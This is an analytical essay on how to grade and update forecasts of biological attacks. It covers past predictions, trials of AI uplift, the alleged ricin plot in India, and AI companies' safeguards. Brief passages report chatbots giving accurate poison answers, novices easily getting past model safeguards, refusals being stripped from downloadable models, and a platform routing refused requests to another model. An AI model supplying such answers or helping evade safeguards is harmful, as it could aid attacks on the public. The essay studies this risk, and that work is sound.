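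Later writers presented the number as the experts' own estimate. A 2005 thesis kept the words "as high as" but credited the figure to the nation's leading experts (quoted in Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2024). Righetti omits "as high as" and writes that experts estimated a 50% likelihood.

The biological forecast did reasonably well. The public record contains no such attack in the ten years after the survey, and the median answers had implied a 90% chance of no attack over five years and 80% over ten. Someone who had put the five-year risk at 1% would have given no attack a 99% chance, so the first five years favour that forecast over the median by only 1.1 to one. The full ten years are much stronger evidence against the four respondents who put the ten-year risk at 97% or more, because they had left at most a 3% chance of no attack.

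The combined 50% forecast is harder to grade. Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out a wave of chemical attacks in 2007, well within the five years, but it is unclear whether any of them counts as "major". Even if none does, that would not show that the forecast was wrong, because it also implied a 50% chance of no major attack.

A 50% chance of an attack over five years is about 13% a year if the risk is the same every year. After four years without an attack, the chance for the fifth is still about 13%, because a year without an attack doesn't make one more likely the next year. A December 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) made the natural mistake of reasoning that, since four years had passed without the worst happening, 2010 would have to be gruesome for the estimates to be valid.

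### "More likely than not" by 2013

In December 2008 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism made a bolder forecast. Congress had set up the commission, with Bob Graham as chairman and Jim Talent as vice-chairman. In its report, *World at Risk*, the commission wrote that it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction "somewhere in the world by the end of 2013". It also thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. The prediction drew more attention and criticism than the commission's 15 recommendations, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*.

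The forecast set no minimum number of deaths, so whether it came true depends on what counts as using such a weapon. START's database has 284 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or attempts in 35 years, about eight a year. The forecast was almost certain to come true if a poisoned letter or a small chlorine bomb counts, but it failed if only a biological or nuclear attack with many deaths does.

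The forecast also came with the condition "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". A defender can say that governments did act, though a critic can reply that they didn't do nearly enough. Neither can show what would have happened otherwise, so the forecast would have been hard to prove wrong.

The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast in January 2010 with the same deadline. By then, nearly 14 of the original 61 months had passed. If the commissioners had started at 50% and assumed a steady rate, they should have lowered their estimate to about 42%. To still believe that an attack was more likely than not, they would have had to start at about 60% or learn something that made the remaining years seem more dangerous.

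A decade later, in *Pandemic series*, Anthony asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about "a significant bioterror attack by 2025", and the median answer from 132 people was again 50%. If "significant" means fatal, Olvera counts no such attack after 2001.

On strict readings, then, none of the three events forecast at about 50% happened. If the forecasts were well calibrated and independent, that would happen one time in eight. It would happen more often here, because the first two forecasts cover some of the same years and much the same groups. This is mild evidence that people who put the chance of such attacks at 50% overestimate it. It is weaker evidence about specialists in general, because people remember alarming forecasts, while few writers quote the Lugar survey's median of 10%.

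### A million casualties by 2020

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, offered a bet that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. The bet covered accidents ("bioerror") as well as attacks. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted it in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity.

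*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021), which the two men wrote together, explains their disagreement. Pinker thought the odds were against any extreme and specific kind of event that had never happened. He also argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Rees replied that rare, extreme events dominate the total risk from pandemics, so a long run of improvement can make people overconfident. He also said he fervently hoped to lose the bet. His willingness to bet is a poor guide to the probability he had in mind, because the stake was small and the money was going to charity.

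COVID-19 then killed far more people than the bet required. The terms excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. When the bet came due in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to humans, which would have meant Pinker won. But he and Rees agreed they couldn't dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and they postponed the settlement. In June 2021 they wrote that most experts still favoured an animal origin and that the bet might never be settled. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to end up paying, and thought that would be the wrong result.

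So neither man has lost, and the bet can't yet support anyone's view of the risk. Even if investigators proved that the virus leaked from a laboratory, the bet would be weak evidence about attacks, because a leak would be an accident.

Other people have found ways round this deadlock. In a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran on catastrophic risks, organisers planned to ask a panel of experts for the probability that an outbreak had come from a laboratory. An outbreak with a 30% chance of a laboratory origin would count as 0.3 of an event, as Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The blogger Scott Alexander bet on forecasters' opinions rather than on the origin itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, he reports winning $250,000 in a bet on whether two more years of evidence would move superforecasters towards a laboratory origin.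 They continued to favour a natural origin at about the same rate.

When it is uncertain whether an event happened, counting it as a fraction can change which forecaster did better. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose one person had given Rees's event a 50% chance and another had given it 5%. The first scores 0.25 whatever the virus's origin. The second scores 0.0025 if the origin was natural and about 0.90 if it wasn't. If we weight those two scores by the chance of each origin, the 5% forecast does worse once the chance of a human cause exceeds 27.5%. A grader who thinks a laboratory leak is unlikely, at 30%, would therefore still rate the 50% forecast as better.

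### Amodei's two to three years

In July 2023 Dario Amodei gave a US Senate subcommittee a much shorter timeline. He said that if AI kept improving at the same pace, it might well supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks within two to three years, unless someone put safeguards in place. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) adopts the testimony's division of AI risks by time, which places biological weapons after cyberattacks and misinformation and before the loss of control over very advanced AI.

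The window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Amodei was forecasting what AI would be able to do, so the absence of any publicly known AI-enabled attack in that period doesn't count against him. His forecast looks good on the knowledge AI would have. Models were outscoring virologists on a troubleshooting test before the window opened, and in June 2026 Anthropic treated its newest models as able to help with known weapons. But it remains unproven that AI has made many more people able to carry out an attack. The only large laboratory trial used models from the start of the window and found no significant benefit for novices, and nobody has repeated it with newer models.

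The grade is less certain than it would be for a weather forecast, partly because "might well" doesn't specify a probability, so a partial outcome can't prove it wrong. Amodei also runs the company that decided its own models had reached the threshold. Its staff may be right, but they are not independent judges of his forecast.

### Recent errors in opposite directions

Forecasts about AI capabilities can be checked much sooner than forecasts about attacks. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Most experts also expected the survey's other capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but the institute thought AI had probably already reached one of them, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

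The forecasts in the next survey were wrong in the opposite direction. Before Active Site had results from its trial with novices, the institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry and colleagues report the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the three core laboratory tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
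| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the laboratory work best but were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. But they also expected the smallest proportional gain from AI, with novices' success rate rising from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters expected it to double. So the virologists' main mistake was overestimating novices, rather than AI.

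None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The closest to significance was between the virologists' forecasts of the AI group's success and everyone else's, with a p-value of 0.065, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise about 6.5% of the time if the groups didn't differ. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order more than three quarters of the time. This suggests the groups may differ in skill, but one trial is only a single test, and a group that tends to guess low will look accurate whenever the result is low.

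The same 77 people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, had a similar median of 0.18%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

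The forecasters had overestimated the AI group's success fivefold, yet they lowered their risk estimate by only a third. Their answers about future trials suggest why. They put the risk at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded in a 2026 trial, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. These answers lie close to a straight line, and extending it gives a risk of about 0.2% if no novices succeeded. That would mean about two thirds of the present risk has nothing to do with novices, and presumably comes from states, trained scientists and accidents.

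The answers are not fully consistent, though. People who expected 27% of novices to succeed should, by their own later reasoning, have given an initial estimate nearer 0.7% than 0.3%. Group medians can be less consistent than one person's beliefs, and the hypothetical trial used newer models. Even so, the mismatch is a reason not to put much weight on the difference between 0.2% and 0.3%.

After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range measures how much the forecasters agreed, and they had seen one another's predictions. With 77 people in a group, chance would typically move the result by about three points in either direction. Such slow, steady progress in the laboratory would also be odd after test scores had moved so fast, and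 Parry and colleagues wonder whether it will happen that way.

### Why the dates go wrong

Both recent errors make sense if forecasters expected test scores and laboratory skill to rise together. Developers can train a model on text and test it again within weeks, while a novice has to keep cells alive for days and can ruin the work with one clumsy movement. The people who predicted the trial had also just watched AI pass the virology test years earlier than expected, and some may have overcorrected. People who date the danger by test scores would say it arrived in April 2025, but those waiting for a clear result from a laboratory trial would say it hasn't arrived yet.

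The date of the first attack is even harder to estimate, because it depends on a few people nobody has identified. Righetti's median baseline estimate is that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus, and his attempt rates imply fewer than one attack a century. Whether that attack comes next year or in 80 years may depend on whether one person falls ill, is arrested or has a change of heart. Even if we knew the annual risk was a constant 1%, there would be a 5% chance that the first attack comes within about five years and a 5% chance that it takes more than about 298 years.

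Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in 2025 because it feared roughly what Amodei had described two years earlier, and the experts in the July 2025 survey thought safeguards could remove most of the extra risk from AI. If safeguards work, an accurate warning will look like a false alarm. Williams notes that participants in the 2022 tournament had to guess which policies governments would adopt before they could make any forecast, and suggests asking for separate forecasts under different policies. Those would be easier to grade because graders could ignore forecasts for policies that were never adopted.

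A widely reported warning might instead lead to an earlier attack if heavy media coverage inspires imitators, as Righetti suggests it could.

Another delay is the time it takes for models that anyone can download and run privately to catch up with the best AI models. Companies can't monitor private use, so the risk from a new ability may rise twice, slightly when a company releases a model with safeguards and more when an open model catches up. A forecaster who looks only at the leading models will tend to expect trouble too early, and then be too reassured when it doesn't come. The delay may be short. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, although that measures how fast rivals catch up in general rather than how fast dangerous biological knowledge spreads.

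### A constant risk and a rising one

Even two forecasters who agree about the next ten years can disagree about when the danger falls within them. Suppose one thinks the annual probability of an attack-caused epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths is a constant 1%. The other starts from Righetti's baseline for lone attackers, 0.15%, and thinks the risk will double every two years. (The doubling time is invented.)

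| Years | Annual risk, constant | Annual risk, rising | Total risk so far, constant | Total risk so far, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1% | 0.15% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 3–4 | 1% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.6% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 1% | 0.6% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| 7–8 | 1% | 1.2% | 7.7% | 4.4% |
| 9–10 | 1% | 2.4% | 9.6% | 9.0% |

The constant risk and the rising risk both add up to roughly 9% over ten years. Over the first five years, the constant risk adds up to 4.9% and the rising one to 1.5%, a threefold difference that seems as if it should be testable.

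But five quiet years have a 95.1% chance under the constant risk and a 98.5% chance under the rising one. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so someone who began undecided would favour the rising risk by only about 51 to 49. After ten quiet years the ratio is back to almost exactly one, so the record favours neither forecast, even though the annual risk in the rising forecast has grown sixteenfold by then.

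If the doubling continued, years without an attack would eventually count as evidence against the rising forecast, but the ratio wouldn't reach ten to one until the nineteenth year, when that forecast would put the risk at 77% a year. That is too long to wait to find out which forecaster was right, and no real risk could keep doubling at that rate.

An epidemic would be more informative than its absence, and which forecast it supported would depend on when it happened. An epidemic in the first two years would favour the constant-risk forecast by nearly seven to one, because the rising-risk forecast gives such a low probability of one that early. An epidemic in the tenth year would favour the rising-risk forecast by about 2.4 to one.

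The 2022 tournament's forecasts are a real example of the same difficulty. Its biological-risk specialists expected 3.4 attacks, including those by states, that would each kill more than 1,000 people by 2050, and its superforecasters expected two. If the expected attacks were spread evenly over the period, these forecasts would imply a 38% and a 25% chance, respectively, of at least one by October 2026. None is publicly known. But most teams in the tournament thought technology would make dangerous pathogens easier to produce over time, so they presumably expected more of the attacks towards 2050. If so, the four years without a publicly known attack are even weaker evidence against their forecasts.

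## Updating and deciding while no attack has happened

Years without an attack barely help to tell which forecast is right, so anyone who wants to learn from events has to decide beforehand which other events would count as evidence. Afterwards, people can fit almost any result to what they already believed, for example by deciding that a trial used models that were too old or tasks that were too easy.

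### Committing in advance

Consider three positions on the annual probability of a biological attack starting an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Someone who thinks the danger is overstated might put it at 0.15%, both before chatbots and now. Someone who thinks we have been lucky might put it at 3% throughout. Someone who thinks AI has changed things might put it at 0.15% until recently and 1% today. (These figures are illustrations, since most people who hold such views don't give any.)

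Committing in advance means writing down how likely a result would be if each position were true. Suppose a large laboratory trial of the newest models has a 60% chance of finding a big benefit for novices if AI has changed things, and a 10% chance if it hasn't. Finding the benefit would favour "AI has changed things" by six to one. Not finding it would favour the other positions by 90 to 40, or a little over two to one.

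These two ratios constrain each other, so a person who would become more worried after one result has to become less worried after the other. Someone who starts at even odds, for example, would move to 86% after a big benefit and to 31% after none. They give a big benefit a 35% chance, so the weighted average of the two is still 50%.

| What happens | Position it favours | Roughly how strongly |
|---|---|---|
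| Another year without an attack-caused epidemic | Overstated | 1.01 to one over "AI has changed things", 1.03 to one over "lucky" |
| A large trial finds that new models make novices several times as likely to succeed in the laboratory | AI has changed things | 6 to one over either of the others |
| An equally large trial of new models finds no such benefit | Overstated and lucky, equally | A little over 2 to one over "AI has changed things" |
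| Police foil a toxin plot by someone who had consulted a chatbot | AI has changed things | At most 1.4 to one |
| Police foil a plot in which AI solved a problem that had stopped the plotter | AI has changed things | 5 to one |
| Somebody carries out a small attack with a toxin | AI has changed things | At most 1.4 to one |
| An epidemic starts, and experts can't agree whether it was natural, an accident or an attack | Lucky | 1.9 to one over "overstated", 1.5 to one over "AI has changed things" |
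| Investigators prove that an attack started an epidemic | Lucky | 20 to one over "overstated", 3 to one over "AI has changed things" |

The figures for a quiet year and for a proven attack follow from the three annual probabilities. The figures for the trials and for a plot that depended on AI are judgements, and another person could reasonably halve or double them. The trial figures also assume a study large enough to find an effect, and Active Site's study was not large enough.

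The estimate for the small attack starts from START's average of about 0.8 biological attacks and attempts a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 55%. If AI had doubled the rate, the chance would be 80%, a ratio of about 1.4. This is an upper limit, because a toxin can't start an epidemic.

For the disputed epidemic, we also assume that natural outbreaks and accidents cause such an epidemic in 3% of years (an invented figure). The yearly chance of one from any cause is then 3.15% if the danger is overstated, 4% if AI has changed things and 6% if we have been lucky. Such an epidemic is weaker evidence about attacks when natural outbreaks and accidents are more common.

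Someone who updates this way will move very slowly towards "overstated" and may then have to move sharply the other way within a week. One epidemic proven to have been caused by an attack would undo the shift away from "AI has changed things" that about 220 years without one would produce.

### The alleged ricin plot in India

It can be hard to tell which row of such a table a real case belongs in. In November 2025 anti-terrorism police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor and confiscated three pistols, ammunition and about four litres of castor oil, according to ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*. They arrested two other men soon afterwards. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reported in May that India's National Investigation Agency had charged all three over a plan to poison people in public places with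 ricin on behalf of Islamic State. (The Star dates the doctor's arrest to August, apparently by mistake.)

The arrests and charges are well documented, but the plot is still an allegation, and IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* points out that no court has yet tested the charges. According to the agency, which Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* quotes, the doctor turned his home into a secret laboratory after a foreign handler promised to make him Islamic State's leader in South Asia. Shortly after the arrests, a police source told ThePrint that the doctor had not finished making the poison. Investigators did not know how pure it was or how the men meant to use it.

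The evidence that the doctor used AI is weaker. A lead investigator told the New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. Neither Indian report of the charges mentions AI. WaterISAC's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), which an organisation serving American water utilities circulated, does mention ChatGPT, but a company's software drafted it from Indian press reports and nobody edited the text. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, calls the case an early example of a plotter seeking knowledge from AI, but relies on the same assessment. All these accounts probably come from the Gujarat police.

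Nobody has published what the doctor asked or what ChatGPT answered. OpenAI's spokesperson said the doctor had sought information that was already available online, but she too was relying on public reports.

AI may have assisted the plot, but the available evidence doesn't show that it made a difference, let alone that it enabled the plot. The doctor reportedly had detailed instructions from his handler and also used ordinary search engines, so he had at least two other sources for anything a chatbot told him. Even with a medical degree and outside help, he hadn't finished.

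The plot wasn't unusual either. Animesh Roul's *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India*, written for the Indian defence institute IDSA, counts more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide between 1978 and 2025, none with mass casualties. That is about 0.8 a year, so a ricin plot somewhere in 2025 was more likely than not even without AI. Because so many people now use ChatGPT, some plotters will use it whether or not it helps them.

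The case therefore belongs in the table's weaker row for foiled plots. At 1.4 to one, it would move someone from even odds to at most 58%, and it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the chance of an epidemic. It would move to the stronger row if the doctor's chat logs showed that he had been stuck and that ChatGPT got him past the problem. One such proven plot would also be enough to refute the claim that AI has had no effect on biological attacks. A trial may make the logs public, so people who want to cite the case should say now what they expect the logs to contain.

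### When prevention works

If safeguards prevent an attack, nothing happens, and the warning that led to them looks exaggerated. People often call this the prevention paradox. Suppose AI would raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, but safeguards bring it back down to 0.15%. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is then 98.5%. It would be the same if AI never raised the risk and the safeguards did nothing. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is therefore one, however many years pass without an epidemic.

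People can also use the paradox to defend useless safeguards, by crediting them with every year that passes without an attack. Anyone who invokes it needs some other evidence that the safeguards work.

Blocked attempts are an obvious source of evidence. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the findings. Most of the requests were about poisons, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges thought some of the answers were accurate enough to be deadly. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities.

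ChatGPT answered in at least some of these attempts, which makes those a different kind of evidence from blocked ones. Suppose 100 people received usable answers and none of them attacked anyone. By the rule of three, the chance that such a person goes on to attack would be below about 3%. (The 100 is invented, because the reports don't say how many answers were usable.) Something other than refusals, such as a lack of skill or real intention, would then have prevented attacks.

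But that argument requires someone to know what the users did next, and probably nobody does. The Journal could not tell whether they were seriously seeking weapons or testing the chatbot's limits, according to the Romanian article *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*. One user reportedly asked about ricin and then mentioned killing their parents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* notes that users sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that US law doesn't generally require companies to report such requests.

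The total number of blocked requests across all companies would be useful but easy to misread, because it can rise when detection improves or more people are curious. Following up with a sample of the people who made them would be more informative. If many turned out to have had materials and a plan, and gave up after a refusal, that would be good evidence of prevention.

Researchers could also compare people who use AI models with safeguards to people who use models without them. If refusals are preventing attacks, serious attempts should appear first among people whose models don't refuse. Pearl notes that people can remove refusals from downloadable models, and suggests that uncensored versions of today's most worrying models could be about two years away. If those versions spread widely and attempts didn't increase, the danger was probably small already. A cluster of serious plots that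 relied on them would suggest that the safeguards on other models had been working.

The same comparison is possible between companies that make DNA to order, since some check their customers and others don't. But attackers will tend to go where checks are weakest, so a difference between two companies may only mean that attackers have moved. Something similar happened in one of Anthropic's five cases, where a platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

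An experiment would avoid this problem. Active Site gave its participants models with the safety filters switched off. A future trial could add a group whose models have the filters switched on, to measure how much of any benefit they remove. The filters may not remove much at present. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told the New York Times that the models' safeguards are "like a flimsy wooden fence that is easy to overcome", and most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had little trouble getting past them. If that is typical, refusals by chatbots explain little of the absence of attacks so far.

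### Acting on a one per cent chance

People can think an attack very unlikely and still be willing to pay to prevent one, just as they insure their houses against fire. In Righetti's main AI scenario, the annual probability of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths rises to about 1%, and expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year. He values that loss at about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million per death. The 12,000 is an average across many years. About 99 years out of 100 would have no such epidemic, and the other could have millions of deaths.

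A measure that cost $5 billion a year and removed a fifth of the added risk (both figures are invented) would prevent 2,400 expected deaths a year. That benefit would be worth about $20 billion, four times the cost, even though the measure would make no visible difference in almost any year. Righetti's reviewers were less pessimistic, but even with the roughly 6,000 additional deaths their medians imply, the measure would be worth twice its cost.

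All of this applies only if AI reaches the abilities in the scenario. If the chance of that is one in four, the expected benefit falls to $5 billion, the same as the cost. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten should reject the measure, but should still accept an equally effective one that costs $1 billion. People with different views about AI can therefore agree on cheap safeguards. Expensive ones may be contentious even among people who agree about AI.

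Critics object that this kind of reasoning can justify anything, because an advocate can always choose a disaster large enough to outweigh the cost of a policy. For example, a 0.001% annual chance of an epidemic that kills eight billion people comes to 80,000 expected deaths a year, more than six times Righetti's figure, and nobody can prove that 0.001% is too high.

This is a serious objection to any risk estimate that no evidence could lower. Righetti's estimate is less vulnerable, because a trial could show that his scenario hasn't arrived, but his attempt rates are so uncertain that the true risk could be fifty times smaller. The $5 billion measure would then be worth only $0.4 billion. It makes sense to check whether a decision would still be right if the risk were that much smaller. A fair calculation also has to include unlikely disasters that precautions could cause or worsen. For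 example, a restriction that delayed a vaccine could make a natural pandemic much worse.

Sceptics told the New York Times that limiting what AI models can do in biology could hold back lifesaving work such as drug discovery. Any such harm would occur whether or not there was a pandemic. If the measure in the example slowed research enough to cause more than 2,400 deaths a year, it would do more harm than good even if it were free.

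The broader a restriction is, the more it hinders research. David Manheim suggested to Transformer that developers leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of their training data altogether. He accepted that this would make models less useful for some research and suspected that the trade-off was worth it. OpenAI has taken a narrower approach and gives approved researchers and organisations access with fewer automatic restrictions. That should hinder research less, but it depends on the company approving the right people.

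Manheim also said that most of what people should do about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. The case for better disease tracking and faster vaccine production hardly depends on Righetti's numbers, because both would also help against natural outbreaks and could be worth their cost even if nobody ever attempted an attack.

### Precaution at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have already had to make this kind of decision. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard because it could not rule out that the model needed those protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the standard aims to make models harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to protect their weights from theft. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, and that acting early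 gave the company time to test and refine the protections before it needed them.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as highly capable in biology and switched on the corresponding safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

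The reasoning in both cases depends on how much harm each mistake could do. Unnecessary safeguards frustrate some legitimate users until the company relaxes them, but a lack of needed safeguards could contribute to an irreversible disaster.

Some people think the companies' caution does too much harm or addresses too small a danger. OpenAI's own executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because they feared this would block health researchers. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, told the New York Times that producing plausible text is very different from giving someone what they would need to act. Anthropic still refuses some harmless requests out of caution, which is consistent with her statement because a company can doubt that its model is dangerous and still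 decide not to take the risk.

Other critics think the companies are not cautious enough. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises the Journal's findings, OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after its release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn. It may have had good evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether it lowered the rating because of evidence or commercial pressure.

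Careful wording about uncertainty can be honest and still let a company put off an obligation. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of changing an earlier commitment. Transformer notes that Anthropic had originally promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached ASL-3, and that it had still not officially done so in February 2026. One commenter on the post asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if the model had reached ASL-3.

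By February 2026 Anthropic was applying ASL-3 protections to a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, because of abilities the model had shown. That makes the earlier precaution look well timed, although the company still didn't know how far its test results applied to the real world. Both companies would be easier to judge if they said in advance which results would lead them to relax their safeguards. One reasonable candidate is a large trial finding that current models help neither novices nor trained scientists.

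### Two common claims, corrected

No attack is known to have caused an epidemic, but the claim that "chatbots have been out for years and nothing happened" is too strong. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons or biological weapons, and at least one alleged plotter reportedly used it. Models that might be dangerous are also newer than the claim implies. ChatGPT is nearly four years old, but Anthropic first released a model that it couldn't rule out as dangerous in May 2025, less than a year and a half ago.

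If AI had raised the annual risk of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths to 1%, the chance of one by now would be only about 1.4%, so hardly anyone who worries about AI should have expected one already. A more accurate version of the claim is that no known attack has depended on a chatbot. This is some evidence that AI hasn't made small attacks much more common, but almost no evidence about epidemics.

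The reply that "we have only been lucky" also needs correcting. It implies that a disaster was reasonably likely, so it should include an estimate of how likely. Even if the chance of an attack-caused epidemic were 3% a year, there would be about a 47% chance of going 25 years without one. At 0.1% a year, that chance would be about 98%.

A person who still prefers the higher figure should be able to point to close calls, and Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme wasn't one. Secret records may contain some. The hardest part to defend is the claim that only luck has protected us, because it leaves out the difficulty of the work, the shortage of people who want to do it and the police. We may have had some luck, more plausibly with accidents than with attacks. Whether AI raises the risk from now on doesn't depend on how lucky we were.
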